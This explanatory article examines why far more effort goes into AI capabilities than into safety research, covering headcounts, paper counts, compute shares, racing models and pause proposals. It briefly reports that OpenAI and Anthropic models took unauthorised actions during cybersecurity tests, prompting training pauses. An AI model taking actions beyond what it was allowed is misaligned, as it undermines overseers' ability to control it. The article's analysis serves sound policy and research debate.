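# Why more research goes into building AI than into reducing its risks, and whether AI work should be paused

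## What is the worry about the balance of AI research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. AI research falls roughly into two kinds: capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Far more people, money and computing power go into capability research, and a growing number of people in and around the field think this imbalance is dangerous. Some of them want more safety research, while others want capability research to slow down or stop.

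Capability research includes training a larger model on more text and more chips so that it writes better software, and making an existing model run faster. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said in April 2026 that its model GPT-5.5 had helped tune the chip cluster it runs on, and that one resulting change sped up its output by more than 20 percent. Safety research includes interpretability, which is working out what a model's internal calculations represent, and testing, before a model is released, whether it can be talked into helping with a biological weapon. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned.

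Some work counts as both capability and safety research. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions. This training is alignment work, because it gets the model to do what its developers want, but it also makes the model useful enough to sell. A company could enter the cost under either heading. This overlap matters to anyone who wants to measure or regulate the balance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that a regulator who set a minimum share for safety would have to observe how a company classifies its computing power. Capable models also help with safety research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Claude to speed up its own safety work.

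### The original argument

The best-known statement of the worry is *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a May 2014 newspaper article by the physicist Stephen Hawking with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four scientists argued that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so machines that magnify intelligence could do enormous good. No physical law stops machines from computing better than brains do, they wrote, and a machine better than people at design could go on to improve its own design. They considered it an open question whether people could control such a machine. They thought AI might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, yet they found little serious research on the matter outside a few non-profit institutes.

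The argument also depends on a premise that the article leaves mostly implicit, that research done beforehand can change which outcome people get. If the chance of disaster were fixed, more safety research would be pointless, and the only decision left would be whether to build AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues for this premise directly. He says the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a set probability of catastrophe. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is hard to deny the weaker claim that care makes some difference. Much of the disagreement about pausing depends on how much difference it makes.

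The dangers people have in mind are of several sorts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay, names these:

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them, and people cannot stop them.
- Misuse: someone turns a working AI system to a cyberattack or to bioterrorism.
- Economic disruption: AI changes or replaces work faster than people and institutions can adjust.

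The most serious risks from AI count as existential risks. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. An irreversible loss of control over AI would qualify, but economic disruption normally would not. Bostrom was already complaining that scholars had done more work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks.

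The 2014 complaint is no longer accurate as stated, since the companies that build AI now do safety research themselves. The 2026 complaint is about the pace of safety work relative to that of capabilities. In an open letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety accuse the leading companies of rushing to build highly capable systems before solving the problems of alignment and safety. They are concerned with frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Amodei likewise writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that capabilities must grow slowly enough for prevention to keep up. One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

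### Share and speed

The worry about balance mixes two questions, what share of research effort goes to safety and how fast AI capabilities grow. A person can think safety's share is too small without wanting capabilities to grow more slowly, and someone who wants a slowdown may not care much about the share.

The difference is clearest in computing power, because a frontier AI company divides the same chips among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Most of the changes below simplify rules that Gan studies.

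| Change | Safety's share of computing power | Speed of capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| The company moves chips from customers to safety research | Rises | Unchanged |
| Capability researchers may use only an older model to help them | Unchanged | Falls |
| The company doubles its chips and divides them as before | Unchanged | Rises |
| Capability research stops and its chips go to safety research | Rises | Falls to zero |
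| All research stops and every chip serves customers | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |

As the last row shows, a pause does not automatically mean more safety research, and a pause in which every chip goes to serving customers means less. In Gan's model, the company would still learn something about safety during such a pause by watching the models already in use, but at half the usual rate. Gan assumed that figure for illustration, but it seems right that the learning would slow.

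A complaint that AI is moving too fast has to mean too fast compared with something else, such as the science of alignment or the ability of governments to respond. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. Capability research would go faster, but so would safety research, lawmaking and every other human activity. The same events would happen in less time, and nothing would be more dangerous than before.

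### Differential technological development

Bostrom had already based a policy on comparisons of this sort in 2002. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, and that no ban is fully effective in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still protects most of the ozone, but a single violation of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could end humanity. Governments and funders can still influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology that would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons.

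Researchers usually reply that holding anything back is futile because someone else will do the work. Bostrom noticed that scientists almost never say this when a government offers to increase their funding, although the same argument implies that the extra money is wasted. Self-interest is one explanation, but he also allows a more respectable one. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to the whole world. If the harm will come regardless, even a fairly altruistic country may decide to take the benefit.

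In his answer, he grants for the sake of argument that if research continues, it will eventually produce all the important capabilities that technology can provide. But research might not continue, for example because of a catastrophe. And even if a technology is certain to arrive, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives a year before an engineered virus than a year after.

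*Differential progress*, on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), explains that Bostrom first offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Applied to AI, the idea concerns the pace of research as well as its balance, because people worried about AI see capability research as the dangerous technology. Holding it back relative to safety research could mean more funding for safety, slower development of the most advanced AI, or both.

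The principle does not settle what to do about AI, however, and Bostrom's own two texts differ on the timing. In 2002 he argued for getting superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with other threats, such as weapons built from microscopic self-replicating machines. In 2014 he still thought it better for superintelligence to come before such weapons. But he now argued that the danger of creating it would probably fall over the coming decades, as researchers made progress on controlling it, and that this could justify delay. He held the same principle but had changed his estimate of what the extra time would achieve, or at least the weight he gave it.

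### Halt, pause and pacing

People who want to slow AI down can mean different things. Here, a halt means stopping the development of more capable AI with no date for resuming. A pause means stopping it for a limited time or until some condition is met. Pacing means letting capabilities grow, but slowly enough for safety work and institutions to keep up.

Amodei explicitly proposes pacing AI development. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

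Small pauses do happen. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions their models took during cybersecurity tests. Both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models at the time, so neither company had paused all its work, let alone the whole field.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools a deliberate slowdown would require. Beatrice Nolan (2026) covered it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Readers easily mistake this position for a call to slow down. The employees wanted the option of slowing down, but as the blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they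 did not ask anyone to change pace yet.

### How to count the danger

Whether any of these measures reduces risk depends on how the danger builds up, and the usual tool for describing that is the hazard rate. This is the chance, per unit of time, that a catastrophe strikes at a given moment if none has struck before. The danger over a longer period is the sum of the hazards along the way. Gan's example is a hazard rate of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year. The cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

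1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent.

The answer is slightly less than 12 percent because such a catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in December applies only if the world has survived until then. The chance of surviving the whole year is the product of the chances of surviving each short stretch of it, and this product approaches e^(−H) as the stretches get shorter.

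With small numbers the correction is trivial. With large ones it is not. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed in its worked example. That corresponds to H ≈ 1.39. Halving the hazard at every moment would bring H down to about 0.69, and the probability would fall to 50 percent, not to 37.5. (The 75 percent is a judgment, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.)

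The danger can build up in two ways, which Bostrom calls state risk and step risk. A state risk comes from being in a situation, and it grows with the time spent there. His example is a soldier with his head above the parapet, who is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps it there. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as crossing a minefield, where going twice as fast does not halve the danger. In AI, keeping a given model in use is a state risk, because every further month gives it more chances to do harm. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk.

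It is unsettled whether state risk or step risk dominates. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest step risk among the dangers people create. Bostrom said more cautiously that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the jump from human level to far beyond it were fast. Gan's numerical scenario assumes half of each.

The split matters because slowing down alone does not make anyone safer. If an advance in AI takes a year, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.12 for the whole advance, the total is 0.24, which gives a probability of about 21 percent. If the same advance takes two years and nothing else changes, the step hazard stays at 0.12 but the state hazard doubles to 0.24, so the total is 0.36 and the probability rises to about 30 percent. A complete pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard of the models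 already in use continues.

Delay helps only if people use the time to reduce the hazard. In this example, safety research in the added year would have to cut the total by a third just to keep the probability the same as at full speed. If it cut the total by half, the probability would fall to about 16 percent. In Bostrom's view, state risk in 2014 was low enough that a decade's delay would add very little danger and could leave humanity much better prepared. If more capable models carry a higher state hazard, as Gan assumes, the same delay would add more danger once powerful models are in use.

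Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard rate. Gan notes that nobody has measured it, but Amodei thinks it has risen a great deal. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had too little to study. Now that models can do these things, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

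## How large is the imbalance?

How much an extra year would achieve depends partly on how many people work on safety and how much computing power they have. Nobody tracks this for the whole field, but volunteers, journalists and one of the companies have each measured part of it, using different definitions of safety research. Their estimates of safety's share range from about 0.1 to 12 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they compare safety with.

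### People

The usual estimate of how many people work on AI safety comes from a list of organisations that one researcher compiled in 2022 and updated in September 2025. In 2022, about 300 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) worked in technical safety research and about 100 in other safety work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 figures were about 600 and 500.

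The researcher made the 2025 list by searching for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI search tool, going through each one's website, LinkedIn entries and publications, and guessing how many of its people worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries. It gives the UK government's AI Security Institute 50 people, Anthropic 40, and several organisations only one.

Readers soon found errors in both directions. One, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the research group had about 18 relevant people rather than the 10 listed. The same reader objected that the method counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. It leaves out academics who study the same problems without using the label, and it misses many Chinese groups. In the other direction, a member of a research centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter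 of its broad programme was relevant, and one organisation was listed twice. Another reader noticed that the new version also raised the figures for past years, and suspected that the researcher kept discovering people who had been there all along. If so, the true number today could be one and a half to two times the published one. The researcher attributed the rise to a longer list of organisations and a change in how the model fills in past years.

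The count is least certain for the companies. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated their safety staffing. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were reportedly at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The 2025 list has only 105 people at these companies, 25 of them at OpenAI, even though it includes governance staff.

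Six months of hiring probably explains little of that difference. The more likely cause is the definition of "safety" roles. According to Mentat, the column doesn't define them, so its count may include people who block abusive accounts as well as people who study deceptive models. If Olson's figure is right for the companies and the list is right for everyone else, the worldwide total is closer to 1,400 than 1,100.

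The number of people building AI is even harder to estimate. Olson's percentage compares safety staff with everyone the four companies employ, but many of those people sell the product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17 to 31 percent of advertised jobs at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. If Olson's figure of 3.4 percent is right, safety staff must make up a larger share of the research staff.

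CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a much larger figure. It trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs in American job postings, then used employee profiles to estimate the workforce. It estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems in March 2026. Six hundred technical safety researchers equal about 0.1 percent of that number. The comparison is poor because it sets one country's workforce against safety staff worldwide, and because the workforce presumably includes engineers who build fraud detectors for banks. People who worry about frontier models don't object to that work. They need to know how many people do capability research on frontier models, and none of these counts isolates that number.

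### Papers

Papers are easier to count than people, and machine learning researchers publish much of their work at three yearly conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019, not including NeurIPS 2026. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. It put the rest under general capabilities or under two categories related to safety, one for truthfulness and reliability and one for ethics and fairness. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

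The team also sorted the safety papers by topic, so a sceptic can see what the label covers:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Resistance to deliberately misleading inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people cannot easily check) | 164 |
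| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Control (using a model safely even if it is misaligned) | 9 |
| All other topics | 169 |

Alignment training is often also capability research, and interpretability can help a developer improve a model as well as check it. Without those two topics, safety's share over the whole period falls from 4.2 to 2.2 percent. Someone concerned mainly with AI systems that deceive their developers or escape control would count only the 43 papers on scheming and control, fewer than one paper in a thousand. The team acknowledges that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring headings is unclear, and some of the reliability papers could arguably count as safety.

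Much safety research appears only as preprints, workshop papers or blog posts, which lowers its share of conference papers. But frontier companies keep most of their work on making language models more capable secret, which raises that share. The secrecy probably has the larger effect, because those companies have so much of the computing power.

The papers are also a check on the headcount. For 2026, the team could link only 150 of 954 safety papers to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. They think their method misses about a tenth of such links, which would change little. Most people now writing safety papers therefore seem to work outside the organisations on the headcount list, which supports the complaint that the list is too short. This doesn't show how many full-time researchers are missing, because someone who writes one safety paper a year may spend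 the rest of the year on something else.

### What the companies publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers. A Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and Finke fitted a curve over time for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The decline was the most surprising result, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

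It may be an artefact. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, and a reader of Finke's cross-post noted that the program did not seem to have searched it. Finke also warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, since a company will add a paper to an index even if it would never put that paper on its front page. Every item also counts the same, whether it took a week or a year.

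A second reader argued that nobody can answer the question from public data. Frontier companies rarely publish what makes their models more capable, but they readily publish other science, and DeepMind does a lot of it. Safety therefore looks like a smaller share of DeepMind's research than it does at a company with little else to publish. Finke had assumed that successful capability research would become public after about six months, but the evidence is against this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems.

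Another reader dismissed the exercise, arguing that nothing the companies call safety work could stop the AI they are trying to build from killing everyone. On that view, the companies' safety share is zero whatever they publish. This dispute is about whether the work helps, which better counting cannot settle.

### Computing power

Headcounts also become less meaningful as AI takes over the research. In August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development (R&D), up from below 1 percent in February. Here "led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Computing power is a measure that covers the work of both people and AI systems. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers it among the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D.

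Anthropic released these measurements and a figure for safety in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research. Within the part of R&D that AI systems carry out, the share was about 12 percent.

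Anthropic calls the 6 percent figure conservative. It excludes work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as safety classifiers (separate models that screen for misuse). Safety research also usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety could get 6 percent of the chips and a much larger share of the researchers. These points are fair, but the figure covers one week at one company, Anthropic decided which work counted as safety, and a large training run in another week could change the figure substantially. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such numbers.

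Outsiders cannot yet do the same for Anthropic's rivals. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, but its estimates combine research, training and serving customers, with no separate figure for safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company disclose how it divides its computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their hypothetical example, 64 percent of all computing power goes to capability R&D, 4 percent to other R&D and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers. Non-capability work is therefore about 6 percent of R&D in the example, the same as Anthropic's safety share, but the example may simply be based on Anthropic's figure and is not a second measurement.

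Counting the classifiers in this example as safety would double safety's share, which shows how much depends on definitions. Dean and Larsen argue that with extra checks an auditor could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of total computing power, an auditor could enforce a cap on capability research but could hardly measure safety's share, which is about the same size as the error.

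### Money and the 10,000-to-1 ratio

Estimates based on spending are the most dramatic and the least reliable. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, a web page that collects other people's estimates, puts safety funding at 150 to 400 million dollars a year and capabilities funding at 10,000 times as much. This implies that the world spends 1.5 to 4 trillion dollars a year on capabilities. That is at least 150 times what Anthropic, one of the leading developers, expected to spend on everything in 2025, and it is hard to see who could be spending the rest.

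Someone could easily arrive at such a ratio, though. To use round numbers for illustration, if the world invested 500 billion dollars in AI data centres in a year and a few foundations gave 50 million dollars in safety grants, the investment would be 10,000 times the grants.

Most of the 500 billion does not pay for capability research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Some of that computing power serves customers. If the developers account for half of the 500 billion and spend half of their share on research, the total falls to 125 billion and the ratio to 2,500 to 1. The 50 million excludes the companies' own spending on safety. Adding in-house safety research at only 1 percent of their research spending, far below the share of computing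 power that Anthropic reports for safety, brings the ratio under 100 to 1. Even this ratio compares different kinds of spending, because a data centre bought this year will run for several years, while most of a grant pays for this year's salaries.

Figures for a single company make a better starting point. Anthropic projected 2025 revenue of 4.5 billion dollars and a loss of 5.2 billion, before items such as depreciation, according to figures that The Information obtained and Epoch AI reports. That implies about 9.7 billion dollars of spending, including the cost of serving customers. The breakdown has no line for safety. If half the money went on computing power for R&D, and if safety's share of that computing power was already 6 percent, Anthropic spent about 290 million dollars on computing power for safety research. Both shares are guesses, but one company's internal safety budget could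 plausibly be as large as Longterm Wiki's total for the entire field, and any ratio that counts only grants leaves that money out.

Philanthropic and government funding is just as hard to total, and the evidence for it is indirect. In the conference papers, authors thank Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, in 120 of the safety papers and the next most-thanked philanthropic funder in 10, so outside funding seems to depend heavily on one donor. The 2025 headcount includes about 135 people at the British, American and European Union government bodies for AI safety, roughly an eighth of the total.

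### Which side is growing faster?

If technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, their number grew by about 26 percent a year. The researcher who made the lists got 21 percent by fitting a curve to the years 2010 to 2025. That is probably too low, because the fit assumes that every organisation always had its present size. For example, it treats Google DeepMind as having had 30 safety researchers since 2010. But 26 percent may be too high, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. Total safety staff, including non-technical staff, grew from 400 to 1,100, or about 40 percent a year, with the same uncertainty.

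Capability staff may be growing at 30 to 40 percent a year, according to a rough guess by one of the list's readers. The reader based this on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025 (78 percent a year) and on the yearly number of machine learning papers, which has roughly doubled every two years (41 percent a year). The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people within a single year. But young companies hire many of their people from older ones, so they grow faster than the field does.

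If capability staff grew by 35 percent a year and technical safety staff by 26 percent, the number of capability researchers per technical safety researcher would rise by 7 percent a year and double in about ten years. If the count included all safety staff, growing at 40 percent a year, the ratio would fall. The staff figures are too rough to show whether the ratio is rising or falling.

Computing power has grown far faster than either. Stanford HAI estimates that worldwide AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 36-fold over three years. If safety research had kept a constant share of that capacity while its staff doubled, each safety researcher would now have 18 times as much computing power. It is unknown whether safety research kept its share, because Anthropic has published that figure for only one week.

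Papers are the one measure with a clear trend. Safety's share of them has risen about 25-fold, but the absolute gap has widened. In 2019 the three conferences accepted about 3,000 papers, 9 of them on safety. In 2026 ICLR and ICML alone accepted about 12,000, 999 of them on safety. The gap between safety papers and all other papers therefore grew from about 3,000 to about 10,000.

Safety's share of papers rises whenever its share of the additional papers is larger than its existing share. The gap between the number of safety papers and other papers narrows only if safety gets more than half of the additional papers. Here it got about 11 percent, so its share rose from 0.3 percent while the gap widened.

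### What holds on every measure

| Comparison | Safety's share | Units of other work per unit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff worldwide against CSET's American AI developers | 0.1% | 865 |
| Safety staff among all staff at four companies, from Olson's column | 3.4% | 28 |
| Computing power for R&D at Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 16 |
| Papers at ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 8.3% | 11 |
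| Computing power for R&D carried out by AI at Anthropic, same week | 12% | 7 |

Safety's share is at most about an eighth in all of these comparisons. Finke's method could give a company a higher share, but only because companies can publish their safety work and keep their other research secret.

Safety research has also grown a great deal in absolute terms. The number of papers has risen by more than a change of definition could explain. The headcounts are rough, but critics of the 2025 list mostly think it is too short.

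The absolute gap has also widened in papers and almost certainly in computing power. If Anthropic's R&D computing power has grown by at least 15 percent since 2022, the company's gap is wider now, even if it used none of it for safety in 2022. The evidence on staff is weaker. The safety lists grew by 700 people in three years, while OpenAI alone grew by more than 2,000 in about two, so the gap widened if a third of OpenAI's recruits went into capability research.

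The measurements do not support the claim that safety's share is shrinking. Paper counts suggest it is growing, staff figures are unclear, and there is no trend data for computing power. Safety could still be falling behind, but anyone claiming this would have to argue that the problems are growing faster than the effort to solve them.

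## Why does so much more effort go into building AI?

Researchers have proposed several causes for the imbalance, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, gives economic reasons to expect too little spending on safety but notes a lack of direct studies. The best evidence comes from Anthropic (2026), which reviewed its own safety policy in February. It reported that some precautions might be impossible for one company to take alone, and that tests often left it unsure how dangerous a model was. At least one company's testimony therefore supports two of the proposed causes, rivalry between developers and poor feedback about danger. The other causes are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly theoretical or indirect.

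### Most of the harm falls on other people

A company that makes its AI more capable can sell the result and keep the profit. If the AI then causes a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people who have no stake in the company. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost society 1,000 and the developer 10, and that spending 1 on safety lowers its probability by one percentage point. The expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for society but only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for the developer. That is less than the 1 spent, so the developer does not spend it. The developer would break even only if a catastrophe cost it 100.

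Real companies do spend something on safety, and the example can allow for this if the first units of spending reduce the risk most. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 30 percent, the first unit cuts it by 15 points, and each later unit cuts it by half as much as the one before. The developer gains 1.5 from the first unit and 0.75 from the second, so it buys only the first. Society would gain more than 1 from each of the first eight. We should therefore expect the externality to lead to too little safety research, but not necessarily none.

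The owners and staff of an AI company presumably care that extinction would kill them too. But if they care only about themselves, they ignore the harm to everyone else. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that firms count only their own lost profits, and notes that restraint would be easier if firms also counted society's losses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is fake intimate imagery, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victims. This is already happening. Applying the argument to a catastrophe that has not happened requires an inference from how companies normally behave, though a fairly safe one.

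Safety research has a second externality, because other companies can use its results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and benefits many people who didn't pay for it, which is the usual argument for public research grants. Capability research has the same features, but a company can keep its discoveries secret and profit from them. If a company keeps a safety method secret, only its own models become safer, and a catastrophe could still come from another company's models.

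### Racing

Competition gives developers another reason to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

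A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping safety precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, which comes into play only if this team wins. With n equal teams, that happens with probability 1/n. The gain equals the cost when

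s = µ/(en),

and at that point no team can do better by changing its own safety level, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

In the formula, more teams make the race more dangerous. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its own carelessness does it little harm on average, yet cutting safety still improves its odds of winning by as much as before. With µ and e both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Reducing enmity to e = 0.5 lowers those figures to zero and 60 percent.

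More surprisingly, knowledge makes things worse. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader takes almost no precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble, since they have little hope otherwise. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster at the highest enmity, e = 1:

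| Teams | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can also lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. The effect of information also depends on the model's assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) presents a later model of races between states. In it, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in this model unless a small lead almost decides the race.

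*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the question of balance because it models firms that divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how executives can warn about AI while investing billions in it.

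Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI development is a race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, because in its model a catastrophe harms every rival equally, so the loss cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy. The disagreement is about how much one company's restraint would lower the total risk. Holding back does not protect a company if rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway. But if the company's own work adds much of the danger, Grace is right and racing is a mistake even for a selfish company.

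In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the contest for commercial leadership from that of the externality between companies. In the paper, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule. Removing the contest first closes more than nine-tenths of that gap in risk, but the contest's share depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent.

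These numbers come from a model, not from measurements of real companies. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model's externality also includes only the harm that companies do to each other, not harm to the public. So the result does not show that racing matters more than the externality in the worked example above.

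*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a small race of this kind. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

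The two researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent played no more safely than people facing 60 percent, and participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 percent. The effect of falling behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests. Still, players often chose Unsafe even though they bore the risk themselves, so the temptation to match a reckless rival does not depend on the harm falling on others.

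Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing in the new text that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

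A company may blame its rivals for a choice it would have made anyway. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy already had an escape clause and say they never thought a pause likely. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. So the case shows that competition weakened a promise about the future, but not that it reduced the amount of safety research.

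### Feedback, pay and access

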